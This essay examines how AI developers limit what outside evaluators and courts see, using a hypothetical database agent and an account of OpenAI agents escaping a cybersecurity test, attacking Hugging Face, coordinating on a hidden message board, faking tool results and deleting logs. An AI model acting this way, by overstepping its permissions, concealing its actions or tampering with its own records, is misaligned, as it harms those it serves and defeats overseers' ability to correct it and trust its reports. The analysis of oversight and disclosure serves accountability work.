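# Partial disclosure of AI system behaviour to evaluators, and the reliability of instructions to disregard what was withheld

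## Partial disclosure and the instruction to disregard

Partial disclosure means showing a reviewer a chosen part of an AI system's reasoning, behaviour or records and withholding the rest. The reviewer gives the verdict and may be an outside evaluator, a judge, a juror or software. In a court case, the fact-finder is the judge or jury that decides what happened. A grader is a program or model that scores another model's output during training or testing. An AI judge is a language model that scores or classifies outputs in place of a person, and it can also be a grader.

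Many reviewers work from part of a record, and some have already seen the part they must not use. An instruction to disregard is an order to ignore information the reviewer has already received. Lawyers have argued for generations about whether such instructions work.

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and operate other software, to manage its customer database. In the first week of March, the agent copies customer records to an outside storage account, which its instructions forbid. In the third week, it switches off the backups and deletes the log entries that recorded this. The company then hires a reviewer and asks only whether the agent knowingly broke its instructions in the first week. It excludes the third week from the review, perhaps because another team is investigating it or because the company's lawyers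 don't want it investigated.

The third week is withheld conduct, meaning behaviour of the AI system that someone has left out of what the reviewer is to judge. Out-of-scope information is a wider category that covers anything the reviewer may not use, seen or unseen, such as a newspaper story about the agent. The third week plainly bears on the question. Deleting its tracks suggests that the agent knew what it was doing two weeks earlier, so a reviewer who has heard about the deletions will struggle to read an ambiguous log from the first week as innocent. Real inquiries have also left out later events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, covered events up to 13 July and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

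### What a developer can show

The least detailed record is the final output, the text or file that the system delivers when it finishes. In the March case, that might be a note saying the database is in order. Actions and tool logs are more detailed, listing each command the agent ran and its result. They would prove the copying but might not show the reason for it.

A reviewer who wants to know why the agent acted as it did would turn to its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, cautions that this text may not perfectly reflect the model's internal computations, but holds that the two often correspond in a meaningful way in current models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective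 than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If the agent wrote "the instructions forbid this, but nobody checks" before copying the records, the reviewer would have a nearly conclusive answer.

Often only a summary of the reasoning is available. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, users never receive the raw chain of thought. They receive either a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. Readers of a summary cannot check the decision about what to leave out.

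The developer also has records of how it trained the agent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators a detailed breakdown of the training datasets, but only at an access level that goes beyond current practice. A reviewer who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, can inspect its internal activity or retrain it to see what changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, sets a much lower minimum, requiring only that auditors can send the system queries and read its replies. It expects stronger assurance to require access to the internals, along with incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. These documents could matter a good deal in the March case if the question ever became what the company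 knew.

How much a reviewer loses without one of these layers depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

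### Reasons for holding material back

Companies resist deeper access mainly over trade secrets and privacy. The worry about secrets has some basis, because outsiders can use even ordinary query access to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data or find ways past its safeguards, as Goyal and colleagues point out. The same argument arises in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that judges have overwhelmingly declined to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence.

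Competitors could also copy the model, which is a more acute form of the same worry. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models, and rivals can do it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to hinder distillation. It says it is concerned that copied models inherit the capabilities without the safeguards, though it would have a commercial reason to encrypt the reasoning anyway.

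Privacy can make it difficult to share a log at all. In the March case, the log may contain the leaked customer data, so sharing it in full would repeat part of the harm. Some of the other limits are legal. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions privacy law, trade-secret protection, and export controls that can keep certain information from foreign nationals.

Other material is dangerous to circulate. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, and methods for getting past a model's safeguards. It also recommends keeping a large share of ordinary test questions private, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data and no longer be a reliable measure. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought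 in gpt-oss* tells people who build products on its openly released models not to show raw reasoning text to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal hidden instructions.

A less obvious reason for withholding reasoning text is that publishing it could make it less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal chains of thought, because public scrutiny would put pressure on them to train their models to produce presentable reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour, and people monitoring the text would lose a warning sign. This is a good argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the text to a few auditors who are bound to secrecy.

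Much the same is true of trade secrets, privacy and dangerous content. The concern is that the material will spread, and the reviewer matters only as another possible source of a leak. ISED Canada therefore suggests one level of detail for the public, another for governments and trusted oversight bodies, and another for the developer whose system is being tested.

Fairness to the party being judged is a different kind of reason for withholding information, because it applies to the reviewer in particular, even one who would keep the information secret. Courts, which have the longest experience with this, exclude some evidence because it is likely to mislead, either by stirring emotion or by seeming to prove more than it does. For this reason, they ban character evidence, which stops a party from arguing that someone who behaved badly on one occasion probably did so on another. In *Evidentiary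 Instructions and the Jury as Other*, the legal scholar Sklansky doubts that every such rule has a sound basis. He finds little evidence that juries overrate hearsay, but allows that psychological research may support the courts' view of character evidence.

It is debatable whether the reasoning carries over to an AI agent. If the same model ran with the same instructions in both weeks of March, its later conduct may be better evidence of its earlier conduct than a person's would be, though it may be very weak evidence if the company changed the model in between. The company is also the party with something to lose, and it might have tightened the agent's permissions after the first week. Sklansky describes how courts also keep later repairs like this from counting as proof of fault, so that nobody is penalized for learning from a mistake.

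### Unseen, ignored, or known to be missing

People use "withheld" for three situations that put the reviewer in quite different positions.

Exclusion means that the reviewer never sees the material and doesn't know it exists, so there is nothing to ignore. The March reviewer would receive logs for the first week and a question that mentions no later date. The risk is that the first week looks different without the third, and the reviewer has no way of noticing.

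Withholding information from some people usually requires a compartment, which is an arrangement of people, rules or machines that stops information passing from those who may see it to those who may not. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts the data it holds from AI companies into four classes of increasing sensitivity, from published transcripts to details of training methods and internal incidents. Hidden chains of thought are in the second most sensitive class, and barriers keep the top two classes from staff who do not work with them. Compartments can leak, as METR found in May 2026 when it discovered that some sensitive model outputs had got into a database that a flaw in a public website could have exposed. METR believes no attacker reached them.

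An instruction to disregard applies instead when the reviewer has already read the logs from the third week and is then told to ignore them. A related order, the limiting instruction, allows information to be used for one purpose but not for another. A judge might let a jury use the later logs to establish that the agent had the power to delete files, but forbid the jury to infer from them that it acted knowingly in the first week. Neither instruction requires people to forget, and Sklansky uses this point to answer the old courtroom saying that nobody can unring a bell. People cannot erase a memory at will, but they may still be able to leave a remembered fact out of their reasoning, though it takes experiments to find out how often they succeed.

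Some reviewers know only that something is missing, because they see black bars in a report, a chart that stops on a certain date or an empty reasoning field. They have no content to disregard, but they can still guess at it, and their guess may be worse than the truth. How they should treat the gap depends on why it is there. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. When a court has excluded something for fairness, drawing the same inference would defeat the purpose of excluding it.

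A reviewer can easily move from one of these situations to another. One who starts out knowing nothing may read a news story and need an instruction the same day. An instruction can also do harm when it is given to a reviewer who doesn't need it. If a reviewer has seen nothing from after the first week, an instruction to ignore the agent's later actions reveals that there is something to ignore.

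### Residual influence

Residual influence is the share of a piece of information's effect on verdicts that remains after reviewers are told to ignore it. Measuring it takes three groups of reviewers who judge the same case, with chance deciding who goes into which group. One group never meets the out-of-scope information. Another meets it and gets no instruction, and the last meets it and then gets the instruction to disregard. Write N, E and I for the rates of adverse verdicts in these groups: N for never exposed, E for exposed without an instruction, I for exposed with one. Then

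R = (I − N) / (E − N)

The denominator is the full effect of the information, and the numerator is the part of that effect that survives the instruction.

Suppose 40% of reviewers who know only about the first week of March find that the agent knowingly broke its instructions. That share rises to 60% among reviewers who also read the logs from the third week, and is 54% among those who read the same logs and are then told to disregard them. Reading the logs raised the share by 20 percentage points, and 14 of those points remain after the instruction, so R = 14/20 = 0.7. The instruction removed only 30% of the effect.

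With N at 40% and E at 60% throughout, other results would read as follows.

| I | R | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | −0.3 | Overcorrection: reviewers end up more lenient than if they had never seen the information |
| 40% | 0 | The instruction removes the whole effect |
| 54% | 0.7 | Most of the effect remains |
| 60% | 1 | The instruction changes nothing |
| 66% | 1.3 | The instruction backfires and strengthens the effect |

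R can exceed 1 because an order to ignore something also draws attention to it. It can fall below 0 when reviewers suspect themselves of bias and overcorrect. The formula also works for information that helps the party being judged. In that case E is lower than N, both differences are negative, and R means the same thing.

R is an average over a group, so an R of 0 could come from reviewers who all ignored the logs, or from some who could not ignore them and others who overcorrected. R is also a ratio, so it does not show the size of the remaining effect. An R of 0.7 means 14 extra adverse verdicts per hundred if the original effect was 20 points, but only 1.4 if it was 2 points. When the information has no effect to begin with, E equals N and R is undefined, even if the instruction itself changes verdicts. Something close to this happened in a 1998 experiment by Freedman and colleagues,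 one of the 33 mock-jury studies on Sklansky's list, where press coverage did not raise conviction rates but coverage plus a warning to disregard it slightly lowered them.

Small experiments estimate R imprecisely. With 100 reviewers in each group, the 14-point difference in the March example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 28 points, so the data would be consistent with an instruction that worked almost perfectly or one that had no effect.

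How low R has to be depends on why the information was out of scope. American courts presume that juries follow such instructions, in effect that R is 0, while sceptical judges and scholars talk as if it were 1 or higher. Sklansky objects that both camps skip the useful question of whether the remaining effect is large compared with the errors that occur in trials anyway. If a rule exists to influence conduct outside the courtroom, for instance to encourage repairs after an accident, an instruction that only makes the evidence much less valuable may be enough. The company in the March case, which is to be judged on the first week alone, would find it harder to dismiss 14 extra adverse findings in every hundred.

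## Limited scope and redaction in outside investigations of AI systems

A developer that lets outsiders examine its AI system can limit the investigation by negotiating the questions and dates beforehand, choosing the records they read, deciding which models they may run, and editing what they publish. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident illustrates these limits well because the investigators recorded the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

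In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research on a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the assessment.

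### Agreeing the questions and the dates

The two sides reached their agreement, which listed seven questions, on the day of the announcement. Six resemble questions METR had recently proposed for any investigation of this kind: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. It is also the only question of the seven whose answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI to a test that other people wrote.

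The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. According to METR, the parties also excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

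In effect, the outside investigators were to establish what the agents did and thought, while OpenAI alone would explain why this had been possible and whether it could happen again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for ChatGPT. Both claims may well be right, but the investigators had no mandate to test them and did not see OpenAI's report before both organisations published on 26 August. OpenAI did have outside help on security from advisers including the firm CrowdStrike, which it says validated key findings.

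OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face's report that it cut off access on 13 July independently supports the end date, and the transcripts are consistent with it. The investigators could not check the reason for the start date because anything earlier was out of scope.

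In practice the window was narrower still, because almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July, as does the investigators' short summary. Either way, the window covers the attack on Hugging Face reasonably well, but it leaves out earlier incidents in training and nearly a week in which the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems.

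### Choosing the records

Only the developer knows what records exist, so outsiders usually start with the ones it selects. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a partial reconstruction, about 150,000 entries long, of an unauthorised message board the agents had used. The investigators asked for more, and by the end of their first visit they had about 285 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries that looked like messages or pieces of files.

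OpenAI had found those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to find relevant material quickly, but it doesn't show a reviewer how much is missing. To estimate that, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 48%, but even at the top of that range they would be missing around half of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%.

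The check worked because the investigators could compare two sets of records. With the transcripts alone, they would have had to take OpenAI's word that the selection was good enough.

The investigators had already sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data on 3 August. They offered to continue without it if they could state the gap in their report, and OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. After the check, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

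On this last visit, the investigators learned from the extra records that agents had faked some of the tool results in their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes. The fakes were all small tests and were easy to spot. The first two drafts of the report went to OpenAI without this discovery. If the company had provided no more records after that, readers would have learned that the data were incomplete but not that the agents had tampered with the record.

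### Time on the premises and access to the models

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, but the investigators had six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset, though OpenAI granted several requests. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

The investigators could not take the raw evidence off OpenAI's premises. After their first visit, they could not work on their own unfinished draft at home until OpenAI sent it to them. Some footnotes in the final report show how this limited their work. One describes an agent that seemed to agree to an experiment that would ruin its own chances of completing its task, but notes that the investigators added this account after leaving and never confirmed that the agent went through with it.

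The investigators could not run HPIM (METR's name, short for "highly-persistent internal model"), an unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, powered the rest. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution is defensible for a model that had just broken out of a test, but it prevented anyone on the investigation from putting the same model back in the same situation with one detail changed, which is the most direct way to find out why an agent did something.

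The visits were so short that three people could have read only a small fraction of the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI that they value at roughly $400,000. During the work, OpenAI raised their usage limits tenfold and switched off safety filters that had been blocking them.

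One of the two models under investigation sifted the evidence. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one write-up, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second analysis agent's review of the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had lied. They say that a human given enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

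The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR called for in July. Comparing that list with what OpenAI provided a few weeks later shows which parts of an investigation a developer may find easiest to grant.

| Access that METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
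| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes (ablation) | Outside the scope |

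METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of the narrower kind. OpenAI shared fairly extensive records of what the agents had done, and the largest gaps concern how it had made the agents.

### Redactions and the redaction statement

The agreement let the investigators outline the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators had read was non-public, so OpenAI controlled most of the evidence a reader might want to see, although it had no general right to remove opinions.

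The most visible cuts affected the chain of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, with angle brackets around words whose meaning they were unsure of, so readers can always tell an agent's words from an investigator's. But the original text was often cryptic, and readers who have only a paraphrase cannot interpret the original differently. The investigators declined to paraphrase one extract left out of the 30 because they were too unsure of their own reading.

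OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM, the sizes of the agents' budgets, and details of how often their containers (the isolated environments they worked in) had reset. Some of these cuts leave figures partly unexplained. Beside one chart, the investigators warn that they may have rounded the underlying counts in a way they deliberately do not describe. In a footnote, they estimate that resets wiped out 7.5% of the agents' activity on one measure, but say they think this is too high, for reasons that OpenAI has redacted.

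In a redaction statement near the top of the report, the investigators write that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe the redactions. If they had failed to agree on an important one, the investigators would have used the statement to warn readers that something important was missing. Readers who can't see the removed material therefore have the word of three people who did, which is much better than having redactions with no explanation.

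The statement is narrow, though, because the investigators judged importance by their own conclusions, which answer seven agreed questions. The missing context on HPIM's training might matter greatly for explaining why the agents behaved as they did, but hardly at all for establishing what they did. The investigators flagged that redaction anyway, but the statement's wording would have allowed them to leave it unmentioned. Because the statement is about redactions, it also doesn't cover records that OpenAI never handed over.

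It also leaves out the effect of ordinary editing. OpenAI commented on drafts in several rounds between 2 and 24 August, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Most authors who show a draft to its subjects soften something, sometimes rightly. But changes of emphasis are not marked with brackets, so a reader of the final text cannot tell which passages changed or why.

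A developer can also withhold information without redacting anyone's report. Forlini points out that OpenAI's account omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. The second of the seven agreed questions was about the agents' instructions, which the investigators described in their answer. They say the agents were clearly instructed to use only one intended method and told that any other would count as a failure.

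### The dispute over independence

Some readers objected to calling the report independent. OpenAI chose the dates, held the records and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same investigators back, which critics considered the most serious problem because METR's future access to incidents depends on the company's goodwill. They contrasted this with air accident investigations, which do not need the airline's permission. One critic argued that once the investigators knew the agents had begun coordinating before the agreed window, they should have asked for the earlier records and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused.

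The strongest evidence for the critics comes from the investigators themselves. In a footnote, they write that while drafting and negotiating redactions, they were aware that they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls, but they stand by their substantive claims. They took no payment from OpenAI apart from the credits. They describe its staff as forthcoming, note that it twice invited them back to fill gaps they had complained about, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

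Both sides have a case, because they are talking about different things. The report's answers to the seven questions show few signs of bias towards OpenAI. The findings are embarrassing to the company: about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages, around 700 of them joined an attack on another company, and none of the agents whose transcripts the investigators scanned tried to alert a human. The investigators also tested whether OpenAI's records were complete and published the result. But OpenAI decided which questions they could answer, and rigorous answers cannot make up for that. Readers have good reason to trust the report on what happened between 7 and 13 July, but it is not a check on OpenAI's account of the causes and the remedy.

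OpenAI uses the word "independent" in both of its August publications but describes the work differently in each. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes it as a third-party assessment of model behaviour. The blog post describes it as an independent investigation of "model alignment issues", which could easily lead readers to think that outsiders had investigated why the models were misaligned.

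### Access in other reviews

OpenAI had imposed tighter terms the year before. METR (2025) reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model that malicious users might retrain for dangerous purposes. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR made 17 recommendations, under OpenAI guidelines that specified which kinds were in scope. A developer that must approve the whole text can block the reviewer's opinions as well as protect its own secrets, so the reviewer is considerably freer when the developer can only redact non-public information, as in 2026.

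No single incident prompted METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026 and came out in May. Developers shared raw chains of thought on agreed terms, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. METR had therefore already looked for a pattern of misbehaviour across four companies when OpenAI's agreement ruled out doing so for its own incident.

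These companies have shown outside evaluators far more than they show the public. Google and Anthropic have also run pilot projects with METR on assessing extreme risks. But taking part in one assessment does not commit a company to another, and OpenAI's blog post on the incident contains no promise to admit outsiders after the next incident. The four-part plan of action in its technical report covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not access for outside investigators.

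Proposals for audits would make access less dependent on invitations. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors see internal paperwork, which would have mattered in this case. OpenAI's technical report discloses that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that on 27 June its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a test in which agents were misusing an internal service. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but an auditor with the decision logs could have asked who gave that advice and what they knew. METR's agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

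The same proposal's rule on adverse inferences from unjustified refusals would be hard to apply to HPIM. Containment is a good reason to block access to a dangerous model in the first days after an incident. It becomes less persuasive with time, because a company that can run the model safely for its own research should be able to do so while an investigator watches. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either, which makes the refusal look like caution, but it would be fair to revisit that judgement if they regained access and outsiders did not.

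### Known conduct outside the scope

By the time they published, the investigators knew about a good deal of conduct that they had agreed not to investigate. On 5 August, the first day of the investigators' second visit, OpenAI disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators about the earlier boards. The investigators had also agreed not to examine whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. That question became more important after publication, when *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that independent researchers had identified further targets.

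METR describes no term requiring the investigators to ignore what they knew. The agreement restricted what they would investigate and what they could publish, but they were free to use the rest of what they knew in their own reasoning. The 2025 agreement similarly controlled which recommendations were in scope and what METR could post, and METR mentions no duty to disregard anything it had seen.

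The investigators kept events after 13 July out of their results, and cut off their graphs at that date where the data ran past it, but they let those events lower their confidence in the evidence. According to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, the agents had gained administrator rights over the machines hosting the message board by 19 July, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think this unlikely but cannot rule it out, and they had no transcripts from those days to check. They also found no agent that had rewritten its own past record in the transcripts by 13 July, but they cannot say that none succeeded later.

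An instruction to disregard everything after 13 July would have forced the investigators to drop both warnings, and readers would have trusted the records more than the investigators did. In the March case, too, later tampering cast doubt on evidence of earlier conduct. A company that wants a review limited to certain dates could reasonably stop the reviewer from reporting on later conduct, but stopping the reviewer from considering it would risk a less accurate verdict on the chosen dates.

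It is unknown how much the investigators' knowledge of the excluded months affected their reading of the July transcripts. They might have judged the agents' cooperation to be more innocent if they had believed it first appeared on 8 July. Measuring this effect would require a second team to read the same transcripts without ever having heard of the earlier boards.

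## How courts withhold evidence about AI systems and when they rely on an instruction

METR's investigators saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over records and can penalise it for destroying them. But companies have many ways to resist, and the people suing them often get the records only in edited or anonymised form, or can view them only under supervision.

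Courts withhold evidence about AI systems mostly before trial, in discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. The arguments at that stage are mainly about secrecy and cost. At trial, the judge decides which evidence the fact-finder may hear, and fairness matters more. This is also when judges give instructions to disregard and limiting instructions.

### Reasons for refusing access

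In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng examine disputes over access to AI systems and older automated ones. They started from cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, followed citations from one case to the next, and used AI research tools to find obscure orders in court dockets. They then coded 13 cases or groups of cases for ten recurring arguments. This method is good for learning how companies argue, but it can't show how often they win, because nobody knows how many less-publicized disputes the search missed.

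One common argument is that a person made the real decision and the software only helped. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), applicants refused a Canadian study permit asked for spreadsheets from Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details to immigration officers. The court accepted the government's description of Chinook as a way of organising information, which made the spreadsheets unnecessary and the officer's working notes barely relevant. The immigration department had in any case routinely deleted the spreadsheets every day.

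A company can also concede that the evidence matters but argue that producing it would be too expensive, reveal trade secrets or violate users' privacy. Some of these claims prove weak when examined. In a lawsuit over fraud-detection software, Michigan's unemployment agency proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing every page and scanning the printouts. Opposing lawyers said that a single database query could extract the same data.

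Arguments for withholding evidence work best in combination. People who want access have to show why they need it, but often they can't do so without the evidence itself. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, the plaintiffs asked for the data Workday had used to test its tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed out that the company's own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted Workday's statement.

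### The source code of DNA programs

The longest series of these disputes concerns TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that analyses samples containing DNA from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sample is if it contains the suspect's DNA than if it does not. Defendants argue that they cannot challenge this number without the source code.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng found 24 criminal proceedings in which the defence had contested access to the code, and courts refused access in 21 of them. Thirteen cases arose under the *Frye* test, in which a judge asks whether scientists in the field generally accept the method, and courts refused access in 12. Four arose under *Daubert*, in which a judge also considers whether anyone can test the method and how often it errs. Those questions seem to give a better reason for opening the code, but courts refused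 in three of the four cases. Four cases are too few to compare the rates, but they show no sign that *Daubert* helped defendants. The other seven cases arose under Georgia's and Virginia's own standards, and courts ordered disclosure in only one.

*People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, decided in California in 2015, is typical of the refusals. The appeal court overturned a trial judge's order to disclose TrueAllele's code. It reasoned that the defence already understood the program's method from patents and published articles, which weakened the defence's claim to need the code. The court also accepted studies that had tested the program's accuracy, although much of this evidence came from TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

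In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court looked at the same kind of evidence and reached the opposite result. It found that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 studies of the program's accuracy. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The prosecution also relied on rulings elsewhere that had admitted TrueAllele, but the New Jersey judges called these a "house of cards" because each court had trusted the same developer's evidence. The version used in Pickett's case was also newer than every study the prosecution cited.

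The defence in *Pickett* could point to an example of what a code review can find, which the defence in *Chubbs* did not have. In 2016, a federal judge in New York had ordered disclosure of the code of FST, a DNA program that uses the same general method as TrueAllele. Independent reviewers found that FST left certain locations on the genome out of its calculation when they carried little information. Neither the description of the method nor the documentation revealed this, and later work showed that the omission could overstate the case against a suspect.

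FST's flaw does not show that TrueAllele has one, and accuracy studies remain the best evidence of how a program performs across many samples. But in a real case, nobody can check the likelihood ratio against the truth, because the truth is what the parties dispute. A written method also leaves many choices to the programmer, and reading the code is a way to find out what they were. The FST audit is evidence against the *Chubbs* court's view that a description is enough.

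All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code ruled relatively late in the series, and in each case the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. This may be the start of a trend. It also means that defendants could not convincingly explain why they needed to see TrueAllele's code until another court had opened another company's program to review.

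### Protective orders, closed rooms and samples

Courts usually have options between full publication and no disclosure. One is a protective order, which lets the opposing party see confidential material but restricts who may read it and what they may do with it. How useful this access is depends largely on the terms. Before the appeal in *Pickett*, Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, without electronic devices or internet access, taking notes only by hand. The expert would have faced an automatic $1 million liability for a breach and would have needed $3 million of insurance. The court decided that these terms made a meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order instead.

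Even with generous access, an expert may not be able to check a system if the access covers the wrong material. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over software that scored them on their pupils' test results. Their expert received far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still could not reproduce a single score, because each score depended on the data of every other teacher and pupil. The judge did not order the software company to reveal more. He reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

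This solution deserves more attention than it gets. It protects the secret but stops its owner's customer from relying on the system's output. It works only when the party that benefits from the secrecy wants to use that output, so it would not help someone suing over harm an AI system has already caused.

A group of publishers led by the New York Times has tried several forms of partial access to OpenAI's training data in its copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI let the publishers search the data for their articles on two virtual machines that it controlled. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when their programs and search results vanished from one of the machines in November 2024. The publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the lost material but not the folder structure or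 file names, so the publishers could no longer rely on it to trace their articles. The two sides eventually agreed to search for six-word sequences from the articles and for the publishers' web addresses, a method that would miss a paraphrase on another site.

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often the model had reproduced their work for users. Nearly a year into the case, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with privacy laws and its commitments to users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly proposed a legal privilege for conversations with AI. A district judge upheld the order in June. The parties agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs in September, and in December the court ordered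 OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs.

For the publishers' purpose, a sample of this size could be nearly as good as the whole. If ChatGPT reproduced an article only once in every 100,000 conversations, 20 million logs would contain about 200 examples, provided the sample was fair and anonymising it had not removed the relevant text. A sample is much less useful for finding a particular event. In the March case, a random selection of logs might easily miss the few minutes in which the agent copied the customer records.

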